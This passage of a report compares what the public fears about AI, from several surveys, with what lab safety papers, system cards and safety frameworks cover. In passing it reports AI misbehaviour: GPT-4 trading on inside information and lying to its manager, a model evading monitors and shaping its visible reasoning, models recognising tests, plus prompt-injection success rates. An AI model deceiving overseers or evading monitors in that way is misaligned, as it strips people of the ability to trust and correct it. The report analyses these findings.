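| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |

Experts and the public both worried most about inaccurate information. Equal shares of each group worried about bias, but it ranked second among experts and last of the four concerns among the public, because experts worried much less about jobs and human connection.

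The disagreement over jobs is partly a difference in forecasts. Of the experts, 39% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, compared with 64% of the public. But the experts were more pessimistic than the public about truck drivers, with 62% of experts and 33% of the public expecting fewer jobs for them.

These results represent only the experts who responded, not the staff of AI labs. McClain and colleagues found the experts through the authors and presenters at 21 conferences, some of which covered policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research. Six in ten of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those working in private business.

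Regular users of AI have yet another order of concerns. In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot Claude to an interview that Claude itself conducted. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on 80,508 interviews across 159 countries. Claude sorted the answers, and one person could count under several headings:

- unreliability, such as made-up facts and false citations (26.7%)
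- jobs and the economy (22.3%)
- human autonomy, including AI making decisions without oversight (21.9%)
- loss of thinking skills (16.3%)
- misinformation (13.6%)
- surveillance and privacy (13.1%)
- malicious use (13.0%)
- existential risk, including uncontrollable AI (6.7%)

Bias (5%), environmental costs (4%) and harm to children and other vulnerable groups (3%) came lower still.

People who use a chatbot every day have more chances to notice its mistakes, so it makes sense that unreliability ranked first. In a separate analysis of the same interviews, 79% of those who said unreliability undermined good decisions had experienced it themselves. Worries about losing work to AI were mostly about the future, but concern about jobs and the economy was still the best predictor of a person's overall attitude to AI.

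The order also depends on how Anthropic grouped concerns under headings. Autonomy and existential risk are both about human control. Merged, they would cover between 21.9% and 28.6% of respondents, depending on how many people raised both. At the upper end, the merged heading would rank above unreliability.

Surveys limited to AI users probably understate some fears. In Anthropic's Public Record survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. Dependence on AI for thinking worried 46% of daily users at work and 62% of people who never used it at work. Familiarity may reassure people, or people who were already less worried may be more willing to use AI. However, the Rutgers survey of August 2026 found almost as much worry among daily users as among adults in general.

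### Sponsors and panels

AIPI openly aims to "gauge and shape public opinion", and it prefers to focus on catastrophic risk rather than job losses. Its results on safety rules are still similar to those of the Quinnipiac University Poll, which has no such mission. In AIPI's survey, 80% of voters preferred mandatory safety measures and government approval for the most advanced models. In September 2026, 86% of adults told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. AIPI's influence is easier to see in its choice of questions. A ranking of policies against extreme risks can't show how voters would compare those risks with unemployment.

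Anthropic sells AI and follows the results of its Public Record survey with its own policy proposals, but the survey's main findings are unfavorable to the industry. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution in the survey. There are more reasons to doubt the interviews with Claude users. Participants had already chosen the product, and Claude asked about their hopes before asking about developments that might conflict with them. Anthropic acknowledges that both could have made the answers more positive. The company also chose headings that put complaints about excessive restrictions on AI (11.7%) in the same list as harms to society.

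YouGov, too, has a product to promote, because its April interviews demonstrated the technology behind one of its commercial services. It supplied the respondents for Anthropic's Public Record survey from its opt-in panel. That survey included nearly 52,000 people and has a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, but a large sample doesn't remove the weaknesses of an opt-in panel.

Job loss ranked first in Anthropic's survey but low in Pew's. Anthropic showed people 20 harms and let them flag as many as they liked, while Pew asked for one main reason in respondents' own words. That difference alone could change the ranking, even if the same people answered both surveys. The type of panel is unlikely to explain the gap.

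### Fears that keep their place and fears that move

Five of the surveys covered a wide enough range of harms to compare their leading fears.

| Survey | How people answered | Leading fears | Place of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | in their own words | human abilities and connections, false information, control | below the top four |
| Travis M., October 2025 | rated 16 harms | misinformation, scams, authoritarian control | fourth |
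| Anthropic survey, November–December 2025 | flagged and rated 20 harms | job loss, dependence on AI for thinking, misinformation | first |
| Anthropic interviews, December 2025 | in conversation with Claude | unreliability, jobs and the economy, autonomy | second |
| Change Research, February 2026 | in their own words | job loss, false information, decline of skills | first |

False information is the most consistent fear, ranking in the top three in every row if it includes chatbot errors, as it does in this comparison. Job loss comes first or second in three of the five surveys, but Pew's result means it doesn't lead under every method. The weakening of human skills ranks high whenever people can mention it. It made the top three in the Pew, Change Research and Anthropic surveys, and came fourth in the interviews with Claude users.

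Concern about privacy, bias and harm to children depends much more on whether the question mentions them. More than half of Americans were highly concerned about bias when Pew asked them to rate it, but only 5% of Claude users raised it themselves. Similarly, 52% of respondents in Anthropic's survey wanted the government to act on child safety, while 3% of Claude users mentioned children. Electricity is the top concern when surveys ask about data centres, but few people mention it when asked about AI in general.

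Whether misuse or loss of control ranks higher depends on how the question is put. More people chose misuse when Quinnipiac made them pick one, and more of Anthropic's survey respondents worried about criminal use and about surveillance than about AI "going rogue". In Pew's written answers, however, 17% doubted people's ability to control AI and 11% worried about crime and other malicious uses. Some of that 17% were thinking of weak regulation, so Pew's result is poor evidence that the public fears runaway AI more than misuse.

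## Counts of lab safety papers by topic

Safety papers from AI labs deal mostly with ways to train, test and inspect models, and few cover a particular harm that pollsters ask about. Researchers have counted safety papers several times since 2024, sometimes only those from the labs and sometimes those from the whole field. Their totals range from 80 papers to nearly 4,000 because they searched in different places and defined safety differently.

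### Papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Delaney and colleagues counted papers by the labs themselves, although their count is now more than two years old. They searched the three companies' websites and a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review, for papers from January 2022 to July 2024. A paper qualified if a lab had published it on its website or if its first author worked at a lab. The researchers read the titles and abstracts, checked their choices with a language model, and ended up with 80 papers.

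| Technique | Papers | Share | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Train models on people's judgments, even where people find the answers hard to judge |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Translate the numbers inside a model into concepts that people understand |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Keep a model reliable when it gets unusual or hostile input |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Test whether a model has dangerous abilities |
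| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Find out whether models try to gain power or resources, and reduce the tendency |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Get models to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs of how they will behave |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Make a model worse at certain dangerous tasks |
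| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Create simple cases of deception or other bad behaviour on purpose, to test remedies |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting with one another |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | Limit the harm a model can do even if it works against its developer |

The main technique in the largest category is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated highly. This becomes difficult when people can't tell whether an answer is good, so researchers also try using other AI systems to help. One model can grade another against written principles, or two models can criticise each other's arguments for a human to judge.

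With only 80 papers, each one accounts for more than a percentage point. The first version of the study left out some relevant papers because of faulty code, which Delaney and colleagues corrected in September 2024. A few missing papers wouldn't change the rank of the two largest categories, but they could reorder the small ones.

*How much of AI labs' research is safety?* covers a longer period in less detail. It uses 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Google's Gemini model classified them based on their titles. Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic.

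The fall at Anthropic may not be real. One commenter pointed out that many of the company's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment blog, which the author hadn't searched. Another noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to chatbots, which lowers safety's share there. The method also can't show which harms the labs study. A paper on employment would probably have gone into the "other" category, along with chemistry and company news.

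A more recent yearly review of technical safety research lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI and 6 from Meta for the 12 months to November 2025, including blog posts. These lists are selections, so they don't measure how much each lab published. The reviewers left out misuse and policy and spent only about two hours on each entry. A reader also found three titles in one of the lists that a language model appeared to have invented.

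### High-risk uses and effects

Strauss and colleagues came closer to counting papers by the harm they address. They gathered 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). To find the safety papers, they searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "privacy" and "alignment". They then used an OpenAI language model to filter out about two thirds of the matches, which left 1,178 safety papers.

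The model also sorted the safety papers into eight categories. Company papers were mostly about testing and alignment (getting a model to act in line with human values and intentions). Universities produced most of the work on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers, not just those about safety, for keywords on eight subjects they considered high-risk.

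| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Some of the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24 | 28 | hallucinations, factual error, coding errors |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | hospital, clinician, health insurance |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | finance, financial |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | misinformation, disinformation, spam, phishing |
| Disclosure | 7 | 15 | model cards, audits, testing standards |
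| Behavioural effects | 6 | 16 | sycophancy, persuasion, addictive, reward-hacking |
| Commercial use | 5 | 16 | advertisements, marketing, hiring, recruiting |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | copyright law, dataset licensing |

Altogether, 67 company papers and 217 university papers matched at least one subject. That is 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. None of the papers on behavioural effects dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

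The table gives fractional counts because Strauss and colleagues split the credit for each joint paper among its authors' institutions, a method called fractional authorship. This reduces the number of company papers in the dataset from 2,540 to 1,527. If the credit for misinformation papers is split in the same proportion, the 8 in the table represent about 13 actual papers.

Misinformation papers make up 0.5% of company research (8 of 1,527 papers) and 1.5% of university research (53 of 3,578). Both the counts and the totals are adjusted for authorship. Dividing by the companies' unadjusted total of 2,540 would understate their share. It would also be wrong to divide by the companies' 255 safety papers, which would give about 3%, because only 38% of the papers that matched a misinformation keyword counted as safety papers.

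The result depends heavily on the keywords. "Phishing" counts as misinformation, although it would go under crime in this report's list of harms. The keywords don't include "deepfake", and the search for generative AI papers concentrated on text models, so research on fake images and voices could easily be missing. This report also puts chatbot errors under false information, and adding the 24 accuracy papers brings the total to as many as 32, or 2.1% of company papers, four times the share for misinformation alone.

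A paper on using a language model to summarise financial reports could match the keyword "financial" without mentioning any danger. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical ones counted as safety research. The 4% figure is therefore a poor measure of how much the companies study harm in these areas. It could be too high because it includes papers that aren't about harm, or too low because it misses papers about harm that use other words.

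The count could miss papers on some harms, such as unemployment. Its only related keywords are "hiring" and "recruiting", which are more likely to match a paper on biased recruitment software than one on unemployment. Massenkoff and McCrory's labour-market paper for Anthropic appeared a year after the count ended, but the count could have missed a similar paper from 2024. It also has no keywords for electricity or water.

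The company figures also mostly reflect Google and Microsoft. Google, including DeepMind, accounts for 969 of the 1,527 papers and Microsoft for 369, or 88% together. OpenAI has 64 and Anthropic 62, so a large change in what either studied would hardly affect the overall percentages. Meta also has 64, but its total is probably too low because Strauss and colleagues didn't collect papers from its website.

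### Safety papers at conferences

Counts of conference papers are larger and more recent, but they cover the whole field. Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to pick out possible safety and ethics papers from their titles and abstracts, and a second DeepSeek model to check whether safety or ethics was a main goal of each one. This left 2,182 safety papers, whose share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

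Three techniques account for 72% of these safety papers:

- interpretability (761 papers)
- red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find out how it can be made to misbehave (422)
- alignment training, which adjusts a model so that it behaves as intended (398)

Interpretability leads partly because the count includes general research on how models reason as safety research, even when it uses tiny experimental models. In 2020, more than half of the safety papers were about understanding models, but by 2025 most were about attacking or restricting them.

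About 1.3% of the safety papers deal directly with the extreme dangers that critics often accuse safety researchers of dwelling on. One was mainly about biological risk, and two were about control, meaning ways to contain a model that may be working against its developers. Fourteen were about scheming and deception, where a model hides what it is doing, and 11 tested for dangerous capabilities. Fear of catastrophe can also be a reason for studying interpretability or alignment training, so the small share doesn't mean that this fear has little influence on the field.

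A 2026 tracker of three large machine-learning conferences has similar results. Of its 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026, 657 are about interpretability, 457 about alignment training and 3 about biological risk. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both counts used DeepSeek models and almost the same list of topics, and the three conferences are among Silva and Oduro's ten. The two counts also differ a lot in the smaller categories. The tracker has 55 papers that test for dangerous capabilities, five times as many as Silva and Oduro found at all ten conferences. The tracker covers two more years, 2019 and 2026, which may explain part of the difference.

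Most of the tracker's safety papers don't come from the big labs. Google DeepMind was linked to 107 of them, OpenAI to 74 and Anthropic to 51. Even with no overlap, these add up to only about a tenth of the total. The tracker's compilers estimate that they missed around 10% of such links, which would barely change that share. Conference counts therefore show which topics are popular in the field, not which ones the labs prioritize.

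The conference counts also miss work published elsewhere, since Silva and Oduro left out preprints, workshop papers, journals and industry reports. For example, the yearly review mentioned above lists 22 outputs on control for a single year, compared with two conference papers in six years. Older counts can mislead on this topic too, as Delaney and colleagues found no lab papers on control up to July 2024.

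### How the definition of safety changes the ranking

AI safety research has no official definition, so the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks trends in science and technology, had to write its own. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, staff labelled articles by hand over several rounds, and ETO then built a classifier from their labels.

Delaney and colleagues counted only work on large-scale accidents and misuse, so they left out tests for stereotypes, hate speech and leaks of personal data. They note that a large body of such work exists.

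Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition because it matches the one that labs use in their safety frameworks. They put most research on harm to people and groups under ethics, which has 4,226 papers. The table shows how they classified some of the topics.

| Topic | Papers | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 949 | ethics |
| Fairness in sharing out opportunities and resources | 883 | ethics |
| Interpretability | 761 | safety |
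| Stereotypes and social bias | 690 | ethics |
| Red-teaming | 422 | safety |
| Alignment training | 398 | safety |
| Misinformation and public discourse | 187 | ethics |
| Labour and data work | 58 | ethics |
| Environmental and societal impact | 33 | ethics |
| Surveillance and policing | 27 | ethics |
| Biological risk | 1 | safety |

If safety included all of these topics, privacy would rank first and interpretability third. If only misinformation were added, it would be the fourth-largest safety topic, ahead of the 127 papers on defending models against hostile input. Labour and the environment would stay near the bottom even under the wider definition, so the line between safety and ethics doesn't explain their low counts. The privacy count needs careful interpretation because it includes technical work on training models without exposing personal data. Only 27 papers are about surveillance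 and policing.

The conference tracker has separate classes for ethics and for truthfulness and reliability, so a paper on why chatbots make up facts would not normally be counted in its safety total. False information is nevertheless one of the public's most consistent fears.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) define safety much more broadly, to include general robustness, such as whether a model still works when conditions differ from those in its training data. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both.

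Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for the papers that appear in both datasets. The two teams agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics, but disagreed on most of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety. Silva and Oduro's first screening put only 27% of those under safety, with 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics.

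The way a study defines its classes can also determine its results. Only 8 of the 2,182 papers that Silva and Oduro classed as safety mention race, but their rules class most research on social bias as ethics. They recognised this problem and also checked the language of all 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their class. Only 3 described racial harm in terms of safety. Some of the others were about tools meant to make AI safer, such as hate speech filters that work badly for speakers of African American English.

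Another way to choose papers is to follow citations. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers and collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them. Anthropic's Claude then kept those it confidently judged to be about safety. The database now has close to 4,000 papers, and its author warns that it leans towards the topics of the starting papers. For example, this method would miss a study of unemployment that cites only economists.

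This bias could be large because the two research communities rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of links between co-authors stay within safety or within ethics. They didn't study citations, but if these are similarly divided, a search that starts from safety papers will miss most of the research on ethics.

### Techniques that serve several fears

These studies mostly sort safety papers by technique. In Delaney and colleagues' count, 50 of the 80 papers are on human feedback or interpretability, and both techniques apply to more than one harm. Assigning all the interpretability papers to one harm, such as loss of control or bias, would raise that harm's share by 24 percentage points.

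Either choice has some basis. Delaney and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Templeton and colleagues located concepts inside a language model, including bias, deception, power-seeking and unsafe computer code. Strengthening or weakening these concepts changed how the model behaved. But Templeton and colleagues acknowledged having shown only that the method could plausibly be useful for safety, so it would be generous to count their work as progress on all of these harms.

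Other techniques also serve more than one purpose. Training on human feedback makes chatbots less likely to insult people or explain how to commit crimes, and more useful to customers. Robustness research can make it harder to get advice on biological weapons from a chatbot. It also covers failures on unfamiliar data, such as facial recognition that is less accurate for people of colour because the training data included too few of them.

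Work on honest AI is relevant to both false information and loss of control. When a user seems less educated, some chatbots are more likely to repeat common myths, such as that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. In one experiment, researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a stock trader, and it traded on inside information and then gave its manager a false explanation. Both are failures of honesty, but most people would probably see the first as misinformation and the second as an AI system escaping supervision.

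Sorting papers by technique can also hide research on a harm. Strauss and colleagues found several papers on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users too readily, which could matter for people who rely on chatbots emotionally. Most of these papers were filed under alignment and other general categories, and could be identified only through the separate keyword search.

Silva and Oduro used a fairer test, checking whether each abstract mentioned any harm that AI causes to people or social groups, even in a single sentence. They found such a mention in 11% of safety papers and 78% of ethics papers. Among safety papers, the share was 2% for interpretability, 17% for alignment training and 22% for red-teaming. The test somewhat understates how often safety papers mention harm, since general references to "harmful content" or catastrophic risk didn't count. Still, 37% of safety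 papers didn't describe a harm of any kind.

Safety researchers also rarely study people. In Silva and Oduro's count, 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, about 1% used data from human participants and 0.8% looked at systems in actual use. Among ethics papers, about 10% used data from participants and 5% looked at systems in use. Strauss and colleagues roughly estimated that 15% to 35% of papers on testing and evaluation dealt substantially with what happens after release. Tests of a model alone reveal little about harms that depend on use, such as emotional reliance on chatbots.

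## What system cards test and report

System cards cover some everyday harms that very few of the safety papers counted address, such as chatbots that encourage emotional dependence or give teenagers dangerous advice. But recent reports from OpenAI and Google devote a few pages at most to these subjects, compared with dozens on weapons, cyber attacks and models that act against instructions.

### Pages per harm

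Page counts give a rough idea of which harms a company reports in detail. The table below compares OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) with Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). A section's length is the starting page of the next section minus its own starting page. The figures cover the first 70 pages of OpenAI's card, up to the start of its chapter on severe risks, and the first 91 pages of Google's report.

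| Subject | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour and loss of control | 51 | at least 29 |
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | from page 71 | 12 |
| Cyber attacks | from page 71 | 7 |
| Harmful manipulation | no heading | 15 |
| Jailbreaks and other safeguards against misuse | 4 | 8 |
| Self-harm, violence and other unsafe requests | 3 | no heading |
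| Users under 18 | 2 | no heading |
| Health advice | 2 | no heading |
| Mental-health conversations | less than 1 | no heading |
| Factual errors | 1 | no heading |
| Bias, privacy, jobs, energy | no heading | no heading |

Labs may test for a harm without giving it its own section in the system card. OpenAI's card, for example, has no section on bias, but its image tests include hateful content. Google has a separate model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which may cover some of the everyday harms missing from the safety report. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists that card along with cards for image and video generators, such as Imagen and Veo, which are more likely to include tests on deepfakes.

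Of the 51 pages on misaligned behaviour, where a model does something its developer or user didn't want, 28 are about monitorability. This is the fairly technical question of how well people or other AI systems can detect bad behaviour, chiefly by reading the model's written reasoning. The other 23 pages include tests of whether a model obeys warnings and whether it deceives users about its coding work.

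OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misaligned behaviour in GPT-6 Astra as in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. But Astra was better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and it could sometimes evade monitors when OpenAI told it to try. OpenAI acknowledges that a model may recognise that it is being tested, and that finding no failures in a test doesn't prove the model is reliable elsewhere.

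The companies differ in how they cover persuasion. Google devotes more pages to harmful manipulation than to weapons of mass destruction. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) also has a section on it, alongside those on weapons and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) lists the dangerous abilities that the company tracks under its safety framework: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion isn't among them, although many people fear false information in politics.

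These documents cover the automation of work mainly as a route to more powerful AI. Google spends five pages on whether its models speed up AI research. It found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved, but was not significantly accelerating the whole process. OpenAI's section on AI self-improvement covers a similar subject, and people worried about their jobs would learn little from either company's discussion.

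Anthropic's June 2026 system card is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the discussion forum LessWrong. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, from the same forum, gives the length of the September card as more than 200 pages. Some of this material does not concern harm. For example, Chapter 8 of the June card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, has at least 17 parts and includes Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business.

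Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two versions. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's cards also cover model welfare, the question of whether a model could have interests that matter morally. In the Clearer Thinking survey, AI suffering came last among the public's 16 concerns.

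Tests for biological weapons risk have taken up a lot of space in system cards for some time. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared seven developers and found that biology and chemistry filled 16 pages of the card for Claude 4 Opus. Anthropic reported more than ten evaluations, including a trial of whether the model helped people acquire biological weapons and a test of whether it could get around the screening of DNA orders. The institute found no such tests for DeepSeek's R1.

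The length of a system card is a poor guide to how worried the company is. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that much of a card has to be there in case something goes wrong, even when the results are what a reader would expect.

### What a score means

To test for emotional reliance, for example, OpenAI puts together a set of difficult conversations and has the model respond to them. Another language model then grades each response against OpenAI's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The main measure, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* calls "not_unsafe", is the percentage of responses in which the grader finds no violation of that policy.

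Failures should be more common in OpenAI's current tests of this kind than in everyday use, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models didn't yet handle well and runs the main ones without the system-level safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT. A 5% failure rate therefore wouldn't mean that 5% of ordinary conversations go wrong. The score also can't show how many people have conversations like those tested, or whether those people are better or worse off a month later.

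Comparing scores over time can be misleading because OpenAI keeps changing its policies, graders and test questions. The company warns that results in a new card generally shouldn't be compared directly with those in older ones, and it reruns earlier models to provide a fairer comparison. OpenAI also corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the test incorrectly.

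Some companies report only the change from one model to the next. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives content safety results as a percentage change from the previous model. This shows whether the model improved but not how often it still fails.

Scores close to 100% can hide large differences. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document to make an AI agent do something its user didn't ask for. On OpenAI's internal test of these attacks, the share that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means that successful attacks fell from 377 to 21 per 10,000.

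Even 21 in 10,000 may be too many if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success about 88% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker can learn from failures. Some of OpenAI's jailbreak tests account for this by letting an attacker adjust its approach, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt.

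### New tests for people in distress

Tests for emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies are among the main additions to system cards since 2024. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it still needed better benchmarks in this area. Its *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o, an earlier model behind ChatGPT. On 3 October, the company updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental-health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, added new test sets for emotional reliance and mental health.

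OpenAI said that the October update reduced the share of responses falling short of its standards by 65% to 80%. How much that matters depends on the original share. If it was 10%, between 2% and 3.5% of responses would still fall short, but if it was 1%, between 0.2% and 0.35% would. The figure also measures how closely the model follows OpenAI's own standards rather than how its users are doing.

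The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports separate tests for users under 18 on sexual content, eating disorders, self-harm, emotional reliance, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI trains the model not to take part in romantic roleplay with users it believes are under 18, or to present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with the biggest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities.

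OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for minors switched on, so the results apply to teenagers the system recognises as minors. A 15-year-old it mistakes for an adult might get different answers, so readers also need a measure of how accurately OpenAI estimates age to interpret the scores.

In September, OpenAI was already testing Astra in mental-health conversations with simulated users. In October, its system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) added a section called MentalHealthBench. These tests still take up little space in the cards, but OpenAI now has a regular place to report on a harm that its safety research had barely studied, as far as the paper counts show.

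Some outside evidence suggests that the models have improved. In August 2026, Transluce, an AI research organisation, published tests of 77 model variants from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and assessed 14 kinds of behaviour. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises, but some still struggled when users asked for roleplay or creative writing about suicide.

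Transluce was not fully independent of the companies it assessed. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised data on how people use their chatbots for mental-health support, which helped make the simulations more realistic. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to study how chatbot apps differ from the programming interfaces that outside evaluators usually test. This cooperation improved the tests, and Transluce still reported weaknesses. But the users were simulated, so the study doesn't show whether fewer people come to harm.

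### Developers' reports and outside evaluations

Developers often report little or no detail about harms they could test before release. Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 were entirely by outsiders, 17 were by the developers themselves, and 20 included a developer's results on both its own models and other companies' models. The researchers collected them between July and October 2025.

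Each report got a score from 0 to 3 on each of seven subjects. It got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. For costs and environmental effects, information about hardware or resource use counted in place of a test result.

Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside evaluations scored 2.64. A statistical model that accounted for differences between developers and countries found that developers' reports scored lower on every subject. Their odds of a higher score were about 9 to 106 times lower, depending on the subject.

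Some of this difference comes from how Reuel and colleagues found their sources. They searched for outside studies by subject, so a study of privacy was included because it had tested privacy. They included a developer's report because a model had come out, so it could score 0 on all seven subjects. The comparison is stronger evidence that detailed tests exist outside the companies than that outsiders are more than three times as thorough. In addition, the scores measure how much detail a report gives, so a flawed test described in full could score 3.

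The table shows the average scores of four AI labs, along with averages for all developers in 2022 and 2025. The yearly figures combine Reuel and colleagues' quarterly scores, giving each model equal weight. They cover 17 models from 2022 and 47 from the first nine months of 2025.

| Subject | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI | All, 2022 | All, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
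| Bias and stereotypes | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Environmental costs | 0.0 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Privacy | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Financial costs | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Sensitive content got the most consistent attention. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten representatives of model developers, and one explanation they heard was that companies worry a toxic answer could damage their reputation. Working conditions appeared in only about 15 of the 186 reports (8%), and almost no outside studies filled the gap. Outsiders can't easily study this subject unless a company discloses how many people it employs to label data, and where.

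Environmental reporting shrank the most. Its average had already fallen to 0.6 in 2023, stayed there in 2024 and then fell again. Reuel and colleagues also found that individual companies reported less over time, so the decline did not come only from new developers entering the market. One interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies stay silent about it to avoid looking bad.

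The decline in bias reporting is less steady. The average fell to 0.3 in the second quarter of 2025 and then rose to 1.1 in the third, though that quarter covered only 11 models. Meta's reports show the longer trend more clearly. Those on the early models OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 included strong evaluations of bias, while the latest in the study mentioned it only vaguely. An interviewee from a for-profit developer said that bias wasn't a priority in the current political climate and that "it's something we downplay".

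These averages cover only part of what system cards report, because Reuel and colleagues left out biological risk and similar subjects, which some cards discuss in great detail. A company's score in this study can therefore fall even if it publishes a longer card every year.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures openness more broadly. Its 2024 edition assessed 14 models on 100 indicators, covering everything from the resources that go into a model to its use, and found that reporting was uneven among developers. Some indicators concern risk, such as whether a developer evaluates unintentional harm, but Reuel and colleagues point out that the index treats risk evaluations only in aggregate. It can show that a company reported an evaluation, but not whether that evaluation covered bias, privacy or something else.

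### Effects beyond a model's answers

A test of one model can't measure AI's effect on employment. It may show that the model can finish a programmer's task, but whether employers then hire fewer programmers depends on the price of the model, the demand for software and what competing firms do. Reuel and colleagues left such effects out of their scores, and labs that study them tend to publish the results separately.

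Elections pose a similar problem. An experiment might show that a chatbot can change some people's opinions in a conversation, but even a strong effect in a test could make no difference to an election result. That would depend on how many voters had such conversations, how long the change lasted and whether the other side was using the same technology. A weak effect could matter in a close election if it reached millions of people.

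Meta's high score for environmental costs shows that a developer can report the electricity or hardware it used to train a model. The environmental impact is harder to work out because it varies with the location of the data centre, and one interviewee said that some providers of computing power won't disclose even the zip code. Local power bills depend on all the data centres and other customers on the grid, so even a complete energy report for one model wouldn't show how much it adds to those bills.

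## What safety frameworks and the laws behind them cover

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind deal mainly with weapons, cyber attacks and AI systems that could speed up AI research or escape human control. They have no thresholds for power bills, unemployment or loss of privacy. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. Such frameworks later served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI.

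### The risks each lab tracks

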